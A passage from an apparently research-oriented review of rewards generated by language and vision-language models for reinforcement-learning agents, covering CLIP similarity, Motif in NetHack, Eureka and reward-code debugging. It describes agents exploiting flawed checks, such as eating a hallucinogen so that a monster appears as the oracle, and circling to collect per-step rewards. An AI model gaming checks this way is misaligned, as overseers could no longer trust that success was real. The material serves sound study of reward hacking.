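where proj(s) is the point on L closest to the image's embedding s. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary cosine similarity, while higher values discard more of what does not separate the goal from the neutral description. Most intermediate values brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models.

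This kind of reward suits tasks where a robot has to reach a pose, because one image shows whether it has succeeded. It suits robot-arm tasks less well. *Preference VLM* (2025) and *MARVL* (2026) plotted similarity rewards along correct demonstrations and found that the rewards did not reliably track progress towards the goal.

### Why false positives do more damage

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied how such errors affect learning. They treat the similarity reward as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the best return available from state s. A false positive makes h too high, and a false negative makes it too low. They adapt an earlier result showing that the loss from relying on h is at most a constant times U + O, where U measures underestimation and O measures overestimation.

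- U adds up V*(s) − h(s) over the states that an *optimal policy* visits, so it grows when h is too low.
- O adds up h(s) − Ṽ*(s) over the states that *the agent* visits, so it grows when h is too high. Ṽ* is the best return under the altered reward.

Both sums discount later states. The optimal policy's path does not depend on h, but the agent's path does, because training steers the agent towards states with inflated estimates. There it may encounter more such states, which would increase O further. If h is pessimistic throughout, in the sense defined in the proof, O is never above zero. This explains how false positives can do more harm than false negatives, but it does not prove that they always do, because the result is only an upper bound on the loss.

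Huang and colleagues then tested the idea in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door. They used the game's internal data to reward an agent for following written instructions, and deliberately introduced errors into these rewards. The agent also had a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar states. With curiosity alone, its success rate was 100 per cent, and exact instruction rewards made it learn faster. When it also received small rewards for getting close to each target, its success rate fell to 73.3 per cent. When it could earn rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent, and the agent kept heading for the door without the key.

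An agent with no instruction rewards is the extreme case of false negatives. Missing every success did less harm here than rewarding near misses, but only because the agent had a curiosity reward. Without either reward, it never reached the door, and exact instruction rewards alone raised its success rate from zero to 100 per cent. False negatives therefore do little harm only if something else keeps the agent exploring.

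In another comparison, the researchers either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false ones to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage, but there were also more of them, because a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals.

They also trained agents with real similarity rewards, after fine-tuning CLIP on scenes from each game. The resulting reward models gave high scores even when a clip was played backwards or the instruction had "do not" in front. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. The table shows scores for a version that compares the instruction with only the latest frame. Higher is better, but the scores are not comparable between games. Minigrid is a grid world drawn in simple shapes.

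| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Similarity and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI, and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the plain similarity reward than with no extra reward. The reward model's high accuracy on recordings did not carry over to the situations that the agent reached in training. On recorded test examples from Crafter, 98 per cent of the matches it accepted were correct. But even when the researchers gave rewards only for scores above the threshold used in that test, the agent scored 10.7, compared with 16.8 without any extra reward.

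BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) is their remedy. Earlier systems added up similarity rewards step by step until they reached a cap of 2.0, then moved on to the next instruction. In the invented example, three steps beside the cow would earn 2.37, and the system would treat the cow as milked. BiMI instead gives one reward per instruction:

r = max(1[c ≥ q] − f, 0).

Here c is the similarity score, and 1[c ≥ q] equals 1 if c reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q so that about 90 per cent of known correct examples pass. The term f is the instruction's share of all passes in the previous round of training, so instructions that seem to succeed all the time receive less reward.

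BiMI tripled the similarity agent's score in Minigrid. Combined with curiosity, it clearly beat curiosity alone in Montezuma's Revenge but only narrowly in Minigrid. In Crafter it lowered the score, because f reduces the reward for anything that happens often, and the agent must eat and drink repeatedly to survive. Curiosity alone did much better there than any combination that included similarity. BiMI therefore recovered much of the lost performance, but adding the similarity reward to curiosity clearly helped in only one of the three games.

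Differences in setup may explain why the Crafter result seems to contradict ELLM's success in the same game. For ELLM, Du and colleagues changed the available actions and used captions taken from the game's internal state. Huang and colleagues used the original game, instructions written in advance and a reward model that worked from images. ELLM's results are good evidence that a language model can suggest useful goals, but much weaker evidence that similarity can show when an agent has reached them.

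### Newer models

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations. Recent robotics work often uses generative vision-language models, which take a goal and video frames and write a score or a verdict. These models can still give high scores to near misses. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It also gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

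Agents can learn to exploit these errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent practised a simulated nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

As with BiMI, stricter thresholds help. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small fine-tuned model accepted too many failed attempts when it answered yes or no. The researchers instead accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives in a hand-labelled sample of 40 attempts.

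Wording can also cause errors, especially when a language model writes the goals, since it may phrase the same goal in many ways. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 recordings of real robots against 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. When the rewordings switched between describing an action and describing its result, 30 per cent of recordings received both a failing score (1 or 2 out of 5) and a passing score (4 or 5) with GPT-5.1. The figure was 31 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 16 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each recording had at least five rewordings, so any single one was less likely to change the verdict, with a rate of about 10 per cent for GPT-5.1.

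Larger models were not reliably steadier. The rate was 19 per cent for a Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters and 26 per cent for one with 235 billion. Two much smaller models from the RoboReward project, trained specifically to score robot recordings, had rates of 9 and 11 per cent. Their scores were typically within half a point of human scores, while most of the general models were off by about a point. This kind of training also improved learning on a real robot. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *better reward models for robots*, a robot trained to open a drawer succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the larger RoboReward model, compared with 45 per cent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 90 per cent with human scores.

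### Comparing two pictures

Another approach asks a model which of two pictures is closer to the goal, which is often easier than giving one picture a score. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) trains a reward function on many such answers, but wrong answers become part of its training data. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, instead give each promising picture a rating like that of a chess player. If picture i has rating eᵢ and meets picture j, its expected result is

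Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/C)),

where C controls how much a difference in rating matters. After each comparison, the rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected result. One wrong answer therefore shifts it only a little, and later comparisons can correct it. The agent's reward is higher the closer its current view is to the top-rated picture, measured with an encoder trained on the agent's own observations.

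GoalLadder reached an average success rate of about 95 per cent on seven simulated control tasks, compared with about 45 per cent for the best competing method. Its margin over CLIP is hard to interpret because Zakharov and Whiteson left out the realistic textures that Rocamonde and colleagues had found essential. Baseline results also vary between papers. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the CLIP baseline from *RL-VLM-F* and got better results than that paper reported.

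Ratings average out occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model always prefers pictures in which the gripper hides the object, more comparisons will push those pictures further up the ranking. GoalLadder also requires a goal that a single picture can show, which rules out "open the drawer and then close it again" if the drawer started closed.

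## A NetHack agent rewarded by a language model's preferences

GoalLadder gets its reward from comparisons between pictures. In the earlier *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to compare short text messages from the video game NetHack, and turned its answers into a reward for an agent as it played.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. The player fights monsters, collects equipment and tries to bring back an amulet from the lowest level. Each game has a new computer-generated dungeon. Researchers usually work with the NetHack Learning Environment, software from 2020 that connects the game to learning agents and supplies tasks with hand-written rewards. In one of these tasks, Motif's agent learned to collect the reward by drugging its character. It exploited the hand-written reward using skills it had learned from the language model's reward.

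### From comparisons to a reward

NetHack shows a message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million screens from agents at different stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs from them. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to choose the message more likely to mean progress in the game, or to answer "none". The prompt included a hint to favour a high score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

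Before answering, the model wrote down what it knew about NetHack and analysed the two messages. Its reasoning could be wrong even when its answer was sensible. In one published example, it ranked a message about "a staircase up" and a helmet above "It's solid stone." It argued that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but a staircase up leads to a shallower level.

A small neural network then learns to give each message m a score r(m) that fits these answers. The scores determine the probability that message a wins against message b:

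P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

This is GoalLadder's chess-rating formula on a different scale. Suppose "You descend the stairs." has a score of 2 and "It's solid stone." a score of 0.5. The formula gives the stairs an 82 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to minimise a loss. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to Llama's choice, so it is 0.20 if Llama chose the stairs and 1.70 if it chose the stone. If Llama answered "none", the loss is the average of these two losses, which is lowest when both messages have the same score.

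Once trained, the small network scores messages without calling Llama again, so the agent can practise for billions of steps. LMA3 and ELLM, by contrast, kept calling a language model while the agent played.

### Two corrections

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so the comparisons show which messages are better than others but not which are good. The researchers rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then applied a threshold and a count. The reward for a message m is

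R(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise,

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode.

The threshold reduces noise from the model's mistakes, but it also discards useful information. Many of the lowest-ranked messages describe things a player should avoid, such as kicking the character's kitten. Because the threshold sets their scores to zero, the agent receives no penalty for doing these things. The threshold also does not correct errors in the upper half. For example, Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama tended to rank longer messages higher.

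Dividing by the count limits the reward for repeating a message. A message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, so an agent that triggered the same message forever would earn only about a fifth more than one that triggered it once. The boat in CoastRunners had no such limit on the reward from its three targets. However, the count treats "2 gold pieces" and "3 gold pieces" as different messages, so the agent can still earn rewards for similar events.

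The researchers also trained an agent without the count, and it got stuck in endless loops. Llama's answers encouraged the agent to interact with armour and weapons, a standard strategy in NetHack, but the task offered no commands for using them. The language model's reward had its own serious flaw, which the researchers had to correct by hand.

### Outscoring an agent trained on the score

The agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards did better still.

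The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon because each new level brought points, and it met monsters that were too strong for it. The agent trained with Motif's reward played more cautiously, killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. Many of the top-ranked messages describe events that tend to come before progress, such as a door opening, so the agent did not have to discover for itself that doors are worth opening. A version that rewarded every message equally, without using Llama's answers, performed worse than Motif, so the benefit came from ranking the messages and not just from rewarding them.

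The score influenced Motif indirectly, so the comparison is not quite clean. The messages came from agents trained on the score for a billion steps, and the prompt hinted at what earns points. Without the hint, the agent still played well, but clearly less so. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, which removes the dependence on earlier agents by having a language model label messages that the agent encounters during its own training. The best version of ONI matched Motif on three of four tasks and came fairly close on the fourth.

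That version asked the model whether each message was helpful on its own, without comparing it to another, and trained a small classifier on the answers. Comparing pairs of messages, as Motif does, brought no significant gain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that comparisons might help more later in the game, when messages are more varied. Motif's success therefore supports the claim that language models know which events matter in NetHack more strongly than the claim that comparing events is the best way to extract this knowledge.

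Motif's reward also reduced an unwelcome effect of the game score, which encourages agents to kill their pet. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to kill for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4 per cent of games, compared with 33.4 per cent for agents trained on Motif's reward. The second figure has a margin of 25 percentage points, so the runs must have differed widely.

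### The hallucinated oracle

In the oracle task, the agent earns a reward only when it stands next to the oracle, a character who lives somewhere on levels five to nine. The agent therefore has to survive several levels before it learns anything from the reward, and no earlier agent had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. The agent trained on both this reward and Motif's succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts.

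When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it had done so, they found that it almost never left the first level. Instead, it did the following:

1. It stayed alive on the first level for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which made the character hallucinate. In this state, the game shows monsters as random other creatures.
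3. It found another monster and stayed beside it without attacking.
4. Eventually the game displayed that monster as the oracle, and the task ended in success.

The trick worked because the task checks only whether the oracle's symbol is on a square near the agent, as D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. It does not check whether the creature there is the oracle. "Wireheading" means interfering with the signal on which a reward depends instead of achieving the goal. Here the hallucinogen altered the symbols that the check relied on.

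A reader of D'Oro's post objected that the trick should rarely work. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the character would need around 137 turns beside a monster for a 30 per cent chance of seeing the oracle, and a beginner would probably die first. One of the paper's two lead authors looked at the agent's play again and found that pressing "Enter" changes the hallucinated appearance without any time passing in the game. The agent could stand next to a monster and keep pressing the key without giving it a turn to attack.

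### Which reward was flawed

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that rewards that lead to aligned behaviour on their own can lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent maximises their sum. According to D'Oro, the agent trained only on the task's reward never found the oracle and learned nothing. The agent trained only on Motif's reward did not find the oracle either, but it played sensibly.

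The flaw was in the hand-written check. Motif's reward scored only messages and gave nothing for an oracle on the screen, whether real or hallucinated. It did help the agent learn to survive and fight, which the agent had to do before it could exploit the check. The reward may also have encouraged the agent to eat corpses, because two of the top-ranked messages are game prompts asking whether to eat one. The researchers did not test whether this helped the agent discover the hallucinogen.

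Once the agent had discovered the trick, the weights of the two rewards strongly favoured it. The researchers multiplied the 50 points for passing the check by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1, so success was worth 500 and a new message one standard deviation above the average was worth 0.1.

The term "misalignment by composition" is somewhat misleading because it suggests that both rewards were sound until they were combined. The task's reward looked harmless on its own only because the agent trained on it was too weak to earn it, so the flaw never showed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, more accurately describes the case as a stronger search exposing a loophole that earlier methods had missed. (It puts the success rate at 40 per cent, higher than the original paper's figure.) The idea of composition is still a useful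 warning about testing, because someone who tested each reward by watching an agent trained on it alone would have found no sign of the exploit.

*NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning*, from the task's designers at Meta AI, describes the oracle task and six others as "only proxy tasks" for measuring what models at the time could do. A rough check was good enough while no agent could get near the oracle.

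Because of this exploit, using a larger language model probably led to more reward hacking in the oracle task. Motif's agent passed the oracle check much more consistently with preferences from Llama 2 70B than with those from the 13B and 7B versions, but with the 70B model's preferences it usually passed by hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues treat the higher consistency as a benefit of scale. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8B and 70B versions. They knew that agents could exploit the oracle task and kept it "for completeness", so their success rates on it don't show how well their agents can find the oracle either.

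### A different prompt and a stricter check

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt without changing its basic meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and "progress" with "improvement", and told Llama to comment on its uncertainty. They kept the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, and used the same 500,000 pairs. The agent trained with the new preferences learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle instead of using the hallucinogen.

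Neither prompt mentioned the oracle or hallucination, and the flawed check was the same in both experiments. The change in wording altered some of Llama's answers, which changed the messages' scores and led the agent to explore differently. A reader of the two prompts could hardly have predicted which one would lead to the exploit. In the robot recordings of Jeung and colleagues, rewording an instruction could change the verdict on a fixed piece of behaviour, whereas here it changed which behaviour the agent learned.

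Even with the new prompt, a longer training run or a different random start might still lead an agent to the hallucinogen, so the rewording is not a fix. Two prompts are also too few to estimate how often a harmless change of wording matters. On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues suggest this is because many kinds of play earn a good score, whereas the oracle task defines success very narrowly.

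Changing the check was a more direct remedy. In a modified task, which the researchers call "oracle-sober", standing next to the oracle counts only if the character is not hallucinating. Motif's agent could still solve this task when trained on both rewards, though less often than before, so the combined reward could teach the intended behaviour once the known shortcut no longer worked. Adding the condition took little work, but someone first had to watch the agent play, because the success rate alone did not reveal the problem. The condition also blocks only this one trick, whereas a check based on the game's own record of which creature stands where should rule out any trick that relies on appearances.

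### Steering by prompt

Since the reward depends on the prompt, people can change what an agent learns by editing a sentence in the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the usual hint with each of three others and compared the resulting agents with one trained using a prompt without a hint.

| Hint | Change in behaviour | 95% interval | Examples of messages that rose in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
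| Maximise gold | 106% more gold | 64–157% | "2 gold pieces", "In what direction?" |
| Go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9–26% | "The door resists!", "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." |
| Engage in combat | 150% more kills | 140–161% | "You hit the newt.", "Really attack the little dog?" |

The gold and combat hints had large effects. The hint to descend had a much smaller effect, and some of the messages that rose with it have little to do with stairs, such as one about a full moon, which the agent cannot cause.

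The language model also misread the hint calling for combat, "for instance by killing monsters". The resulting reward encouraged attacks on the player's own pet, which ranked among the worst events under the usual prompt. Klissarov and colleagues found this by listing the messages whose rank had risen most, a check anyone could run before training an agent. This check would not have revealed the oracle exploit, because that flaw was in another reward.

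Each hint also included behaviour to avoid. Under the gold hint, for example, Llama was never to favour agents that fight or go down the dungeon. The published gains cover only the behaviour each hint was meant to encourage, so they do not show how well the agents avoided what was prohibited. The threshold makes prohibitions hard to enforce because it removes penalties.

Zheng and colleagues tested two of these goals, gold without combat and combat without gold, with ONI and a simplified version of ELLM. ONI's agents behaved differently depending on the goal, while the two agents trained with the simplified ELLM behaved almost identically. ELLM's similarity score added up the meanings of individual words, so it could not distinguish the activity the goal required from the one it ruled out.

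### Beyond one game and one goal

An experiment in a single environment can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. NetHack suits Motif unusually well because the game describes events in text and Llama 2 already knew a lot about it. Another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter when the researchers asked about it. The oracle exploit also relied on an unusual feature of the game that lets a character disguise everything it sees. The researchers suspect that misalignment by composition could affect chatbots trained on several rewards, but they did not test this.

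A case from Minecraft suggests that greater competence does not always lead to more reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues describe VPT, an OpenAI agent that first learned from videos of people playing and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. The agent found that if it clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory at the right moment, an item appeared there without being made. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it. A version that had trained further on the first few minutes of human play did not use this exploit. It could make real tools, use them and go on to earn larger rewards. In the oracle task, the episode ended as soon as the agent passed the check, so it lost no later reward by cheating. More competent agents may therefore be less likely to use an exploit when honest play leads to larger rewards later, and more likely to use one when it does not.

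There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with rewards like Motif's. *Motif* compares its reward to a value function, which measures how much reward a state is likely to lead to, because it rewards opening a door on the assumption that something useful lies beyond. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a three-state example, that shifting a reward slightly towards the value function can make the best policy severely misaligned. The agent may pursue a means for its own sake. Motif's count reduces this danger, because repeatedly opening doors soon stops earning reward, but limiting repetition does not guarantee that the agent will go on to the real goal.

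*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used a language model's preferences to train a separate reward for each of five skills, such as going down the dungeon or trading with shopkeepers. Messages alone did not give the language model enough context to judge these skills, so the researchers also showed it the character's dungeon and experience levels and how the game had changed over 100 steps. The agent could then combine the skills to carry out new tasks without further training, but people had chosen and described the five skills beforehand.

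An autotelic agent keeps changing its goal, and a language model that isn't given the current goal cannot judge the agent's progress. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tried Motif with such an agent. In one comparison, the agent saw the same thing in both recordings but picked up an object in only one. The language model treated the task as going somewhere and marked the pick-up as unhelpful. If the goal was "pick up the grey key", that label was backwards, and a reward model trained on it would learn the error.

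The obvious solution is to include the goal in the prompt. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning skills, writes the preference formula with a score that depends on both the state and the goal. But the model's answers for one goal may be wrong for another, as the gold and combat hints showed, so it has to compare the messages again for each new goal. At Motif's 500,000 comparisons per goal, a thousand goals would require 500 million.

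## Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. This takes far fewer model calls than Motif's comparisons, the program needs almost no compute to run at every step, and anyone who reads code can inspect it before training starts.

Engineers mostly write reward functions by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89 per cent said their rewards were suboptimal. Eureka automates the trial and error with GPT-4 and a fast simulator.

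### How Eureka searches for a reward

For each task, Eureka does the following:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes, and some general tips. It gets no example of a reward for the task.
2. It writes 16 reward programs. Each program has to return its parts separately as well as the total, for instance one number for speed and another for posture.
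3. The system trains an agent on every program that runs. A *task score*, which the designers of the benchmark wrote, then measures how well each agent does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program and a log of how its parts and the task score changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

The search lasts five rounds and restarts from scratch five times, so it tries up to 400 programs per task.

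One published example shows how GPT-4 uses the log of a reward program's separate parts. A simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and the program rewarded speed and an upright posture. During training the speed part rose from about 1 to over 200, while the posture part stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture part was having little effect, rescaled both parts and added a penalty for using energy. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When the researchers withheld the log and gave GPT-4 only the task score, results on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average. Two rounds of revision also produced better results than writing the same number of programs in one go.

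Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, from balancing a pole on a cart to opening a bottle with two robot hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed each task. Eureka did better than these experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, according to the paper's summary. In the detailed results, its rewards did as well as or better than the human ones on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That is also 83 per cent, so the figure in the summary seems to include ties.

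The average improvement was 52 per cent on a normalised scale,

(Eureka − Direct) / |Human − Direct|,

where each term is the task score of an agent trained in a different way, and "Direct" means training on the task score itself. If direct training scores 2, the human reward 6 and Eureka 8, the result is 6/4 = 1.5, or an improvement of 50 per cent. The researchers limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. One reward for opening a cabinet reached 11.98.

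The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage by using training settings that suited the human rewards. But it also favored Eureka, whose reward was chosen from up to 400 candidates by the same score used in the comparison, although the final test used new training runs.

### The score that picks the winner

Eureka trains agents on reward functions written by a language model and uses the task score only to select among those functions. Selecting among 400 candidates still optimises strongly for the score. If agents can score well without doing the task as intended, the search will favour reward functions that teach them to do so. Eureka therefore moves the specification problem from the reward function to the task score, which people still have to write for every task.

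This saves work, because a task score is easier to write than a reward. A reward has to guide an untrained agent, whereas a task score can simply check whether the agent succeeded, as it does for nearly all the two-handed tasks.

Some of these tests are crude, however. In one task, the robot has to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, and it succeeds if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. An agent that held the spout there without tilting the kettle would pass, because the test does not check for water. The human-written reward achieved 11 per cent success on this task. When Eureka started from that reward and revised it once, success rose to 91 per cent, but this figure measures only how often the spout was near the bucket. Another task is described as opening a bottle without letting the cap fall. Its test checks only that the cap has moved far enough away, which also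 happens if the robot drops it.

Selection follows the score even when it contradicts the goal sentence. The official description of the DoorOpenInward task, which the researchers gave to GPT-4, includes the phrase "a opened door to be closed". But the score requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the doors are open. A reward that faithfully followed the sentence would score badly and drop out of the search. Selection by score can therefore correct a misreading, or even a wrong sentence, as long as the score measures what people want.

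Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and they tested this with the running humanoid, whose task score measures only forward speed. In a separate version of Eureka, a person watched the humanoid and described in ordinary language what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward from these comments instead of the log. The researchers then showed 20 students who had no part in the project videos of this humanoid and of one trained with Eureka's highest-scoring reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran somewhat slower but had a steadier gait that looked safer.

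### Winning rewards that look wrong

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was merely rewriting published expert rewards. They computed Eureka's reward and the human reward at every step of Eureka's training runs on nine tasks, then measured the correlation between the two. Most of Eureka's rewards beat the human ones but correlated only weakly with them, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlations were negative. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover reward design principles that run counter to human intuition.

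The code of one such reward suggests a less flattering explanation. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand to a target orientation. The reward has a correlation of −0.26 with the human one and a normalised score of 1.45. It contains at least two mistakes:

- One part should reward fingertips for being close to the object. Because of the way the code applies a cut-off at a distance of 0.1, a fingertip at 0.05 earns about 0.61 and a fingertip at 0.2 earns the full 1. A penalty of 0.5 when any fingertip is beyond the cut-off partly makes up for this.
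- Another part should reward the right orientation. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and reversing all their signs gives the same orientation. With one choice of signs, a perfectly aligned object earns 1, as much as an object half a turn away. With the other, it earns about 1.65.

An agent trained on this code did better than one trained on the expert's reward, even though anyone who checked the code against its comments would have reason to reject it. Mistakes in a reward function do not always matter, because the reward only needs to lead the agent to the right behaviour. Reading the code is therefore a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Comparing it with an expert's reward does not help much either, since many good rewards look nothing like the expert's, so most of the assurance comes from the task score.

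Later work tries to remove the human from this step too. *LEARN-Opt*, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), takes only a description in ordinary language. Language models derive measures of success from it and use them to judge the candidate rewards. The paper reports that LEARN-Opt can find better policies than Eureka, even with cheap models. However, as with LMA3's relabeller and judge, the same misunderstanding may affect both the reward and the measure meant to check it.

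### Text2Reward: a person instead of a score

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a person's feedback can replace the task score when GPT-4 revises a reward program. GPT-4 first writes the program from a goal sentence and a compact Python description of the environment. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained on these programs did about as well as agents trained on expert rewards, or better. After training, a user can watch a video of the agent and say what is wrong, without needing to know how to program.

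Human feedback can catch a misread goal. In one task, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up it should lie. The user saw the result and told the system that the torso should be the other way up, and GPT-4 wrote a new reward that produced the intended pose. That correction took one sentence, but checking an agent with thousands of goals this way would require someone to watch thousands of videos.

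### Debugging a reward

Eureka discards bad reward programs without identifying the kind of mistake they contain. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) classify such mistakes and try to repair them. Most of their experiments use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square in the next room. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and gets no reward until it reaches the goal, which an untrained agent hardly ever does by chance.

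A language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 in most experiments) receives a description of the world and writes a program that adds bonuses to this reward. The program can store information during an episode, so it can give a bonus only once. The simplest version of the method, called one-shot, trains an agent with this program for 3,000 episodes.

The refined version begins with a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, the program is good enough. Otherwise the language model receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward and an automatic diagnosis, and writes a new program. Two rules produce most of the diagnoses:

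- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent, the system warns of reward hacking.
- If both are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak.

After up to three revisions, a new agent trains on the final program for the full 3,000 episodes. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, in per cent.

| Task | No bonuses | One-shot code | Refined code | Human-written code |
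|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In the top three tasks, agents learned little from the original reward alone, and even one-shot code helped. In the other three, agents could already learn something from the original reward, and one-shot code made them worse. The largest drop, from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent, was in LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap. Refinement recovered more than half of this loss, but an agent without any bonuses still did better.

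The average success rate of 58.3 per cent for one-shot code on DoorKey-8×8 is misleading because the standard deviation was 47.3 percentage points, close to the maximum possible. Most agents must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the programs, with five random starts each. Which program an agent used explained 96 per cent of the variation in success (95 per cent interval 66 to 100). Training again with a bad program is therefore unlikely to help on this task, while a better program is likely to work every time.

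### Reward flooding

Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake and a rarer one, *weak shaping*, where the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. Weak shaping is hard to distinguish from training that failed for other reasons.

A common mistake was to misunderstand the interface, the list of actions and data that the program can use. In MiniGrid, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent left and right, but some programs treated the action numbers as directions of movement. This differs from a misreading, because the model may have understood the goal and only referred to the wrong action. When the prompt explained all seven actions and every piece of data, none of the final programs contained such an error.

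*Reward flooding* was more serious. It occurs when small payments at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but reaching the goal only about 5 per cent of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, walking forward indefinitely is worth

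0.02 + 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.99² × 0.02 + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0,

while finishing a MiniGrid task pays at most 1. The payments for walking overtake that after 69 steps. The figure of 2.0 is an upper limit, because the agent must turn at the walls and turning earns nothing. But if three out of four actions are steps forward, walking is still worth about 1.5. Reaching the goal would also end the episode, and the payments with it.

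A reader who compared a reward of 0.02 with a reward of 1, without adding up the smaller one over all the steps, would probably miss the problem. The boat in CoastRunners exploited the same kind of flaw, which suggests that language models repeat a mistake people have long made.

Another program for the same task had a subtler version of the flaw. It gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 per step for holding the key while the door was still shut. If the agent never opens the door, the per-step rewards have a discounted sum of up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0. Opening the door ends them and gives a single reward of 0.25. An agent that has not discovered the goal behind the door therefore has an incentive to leave the door shut.

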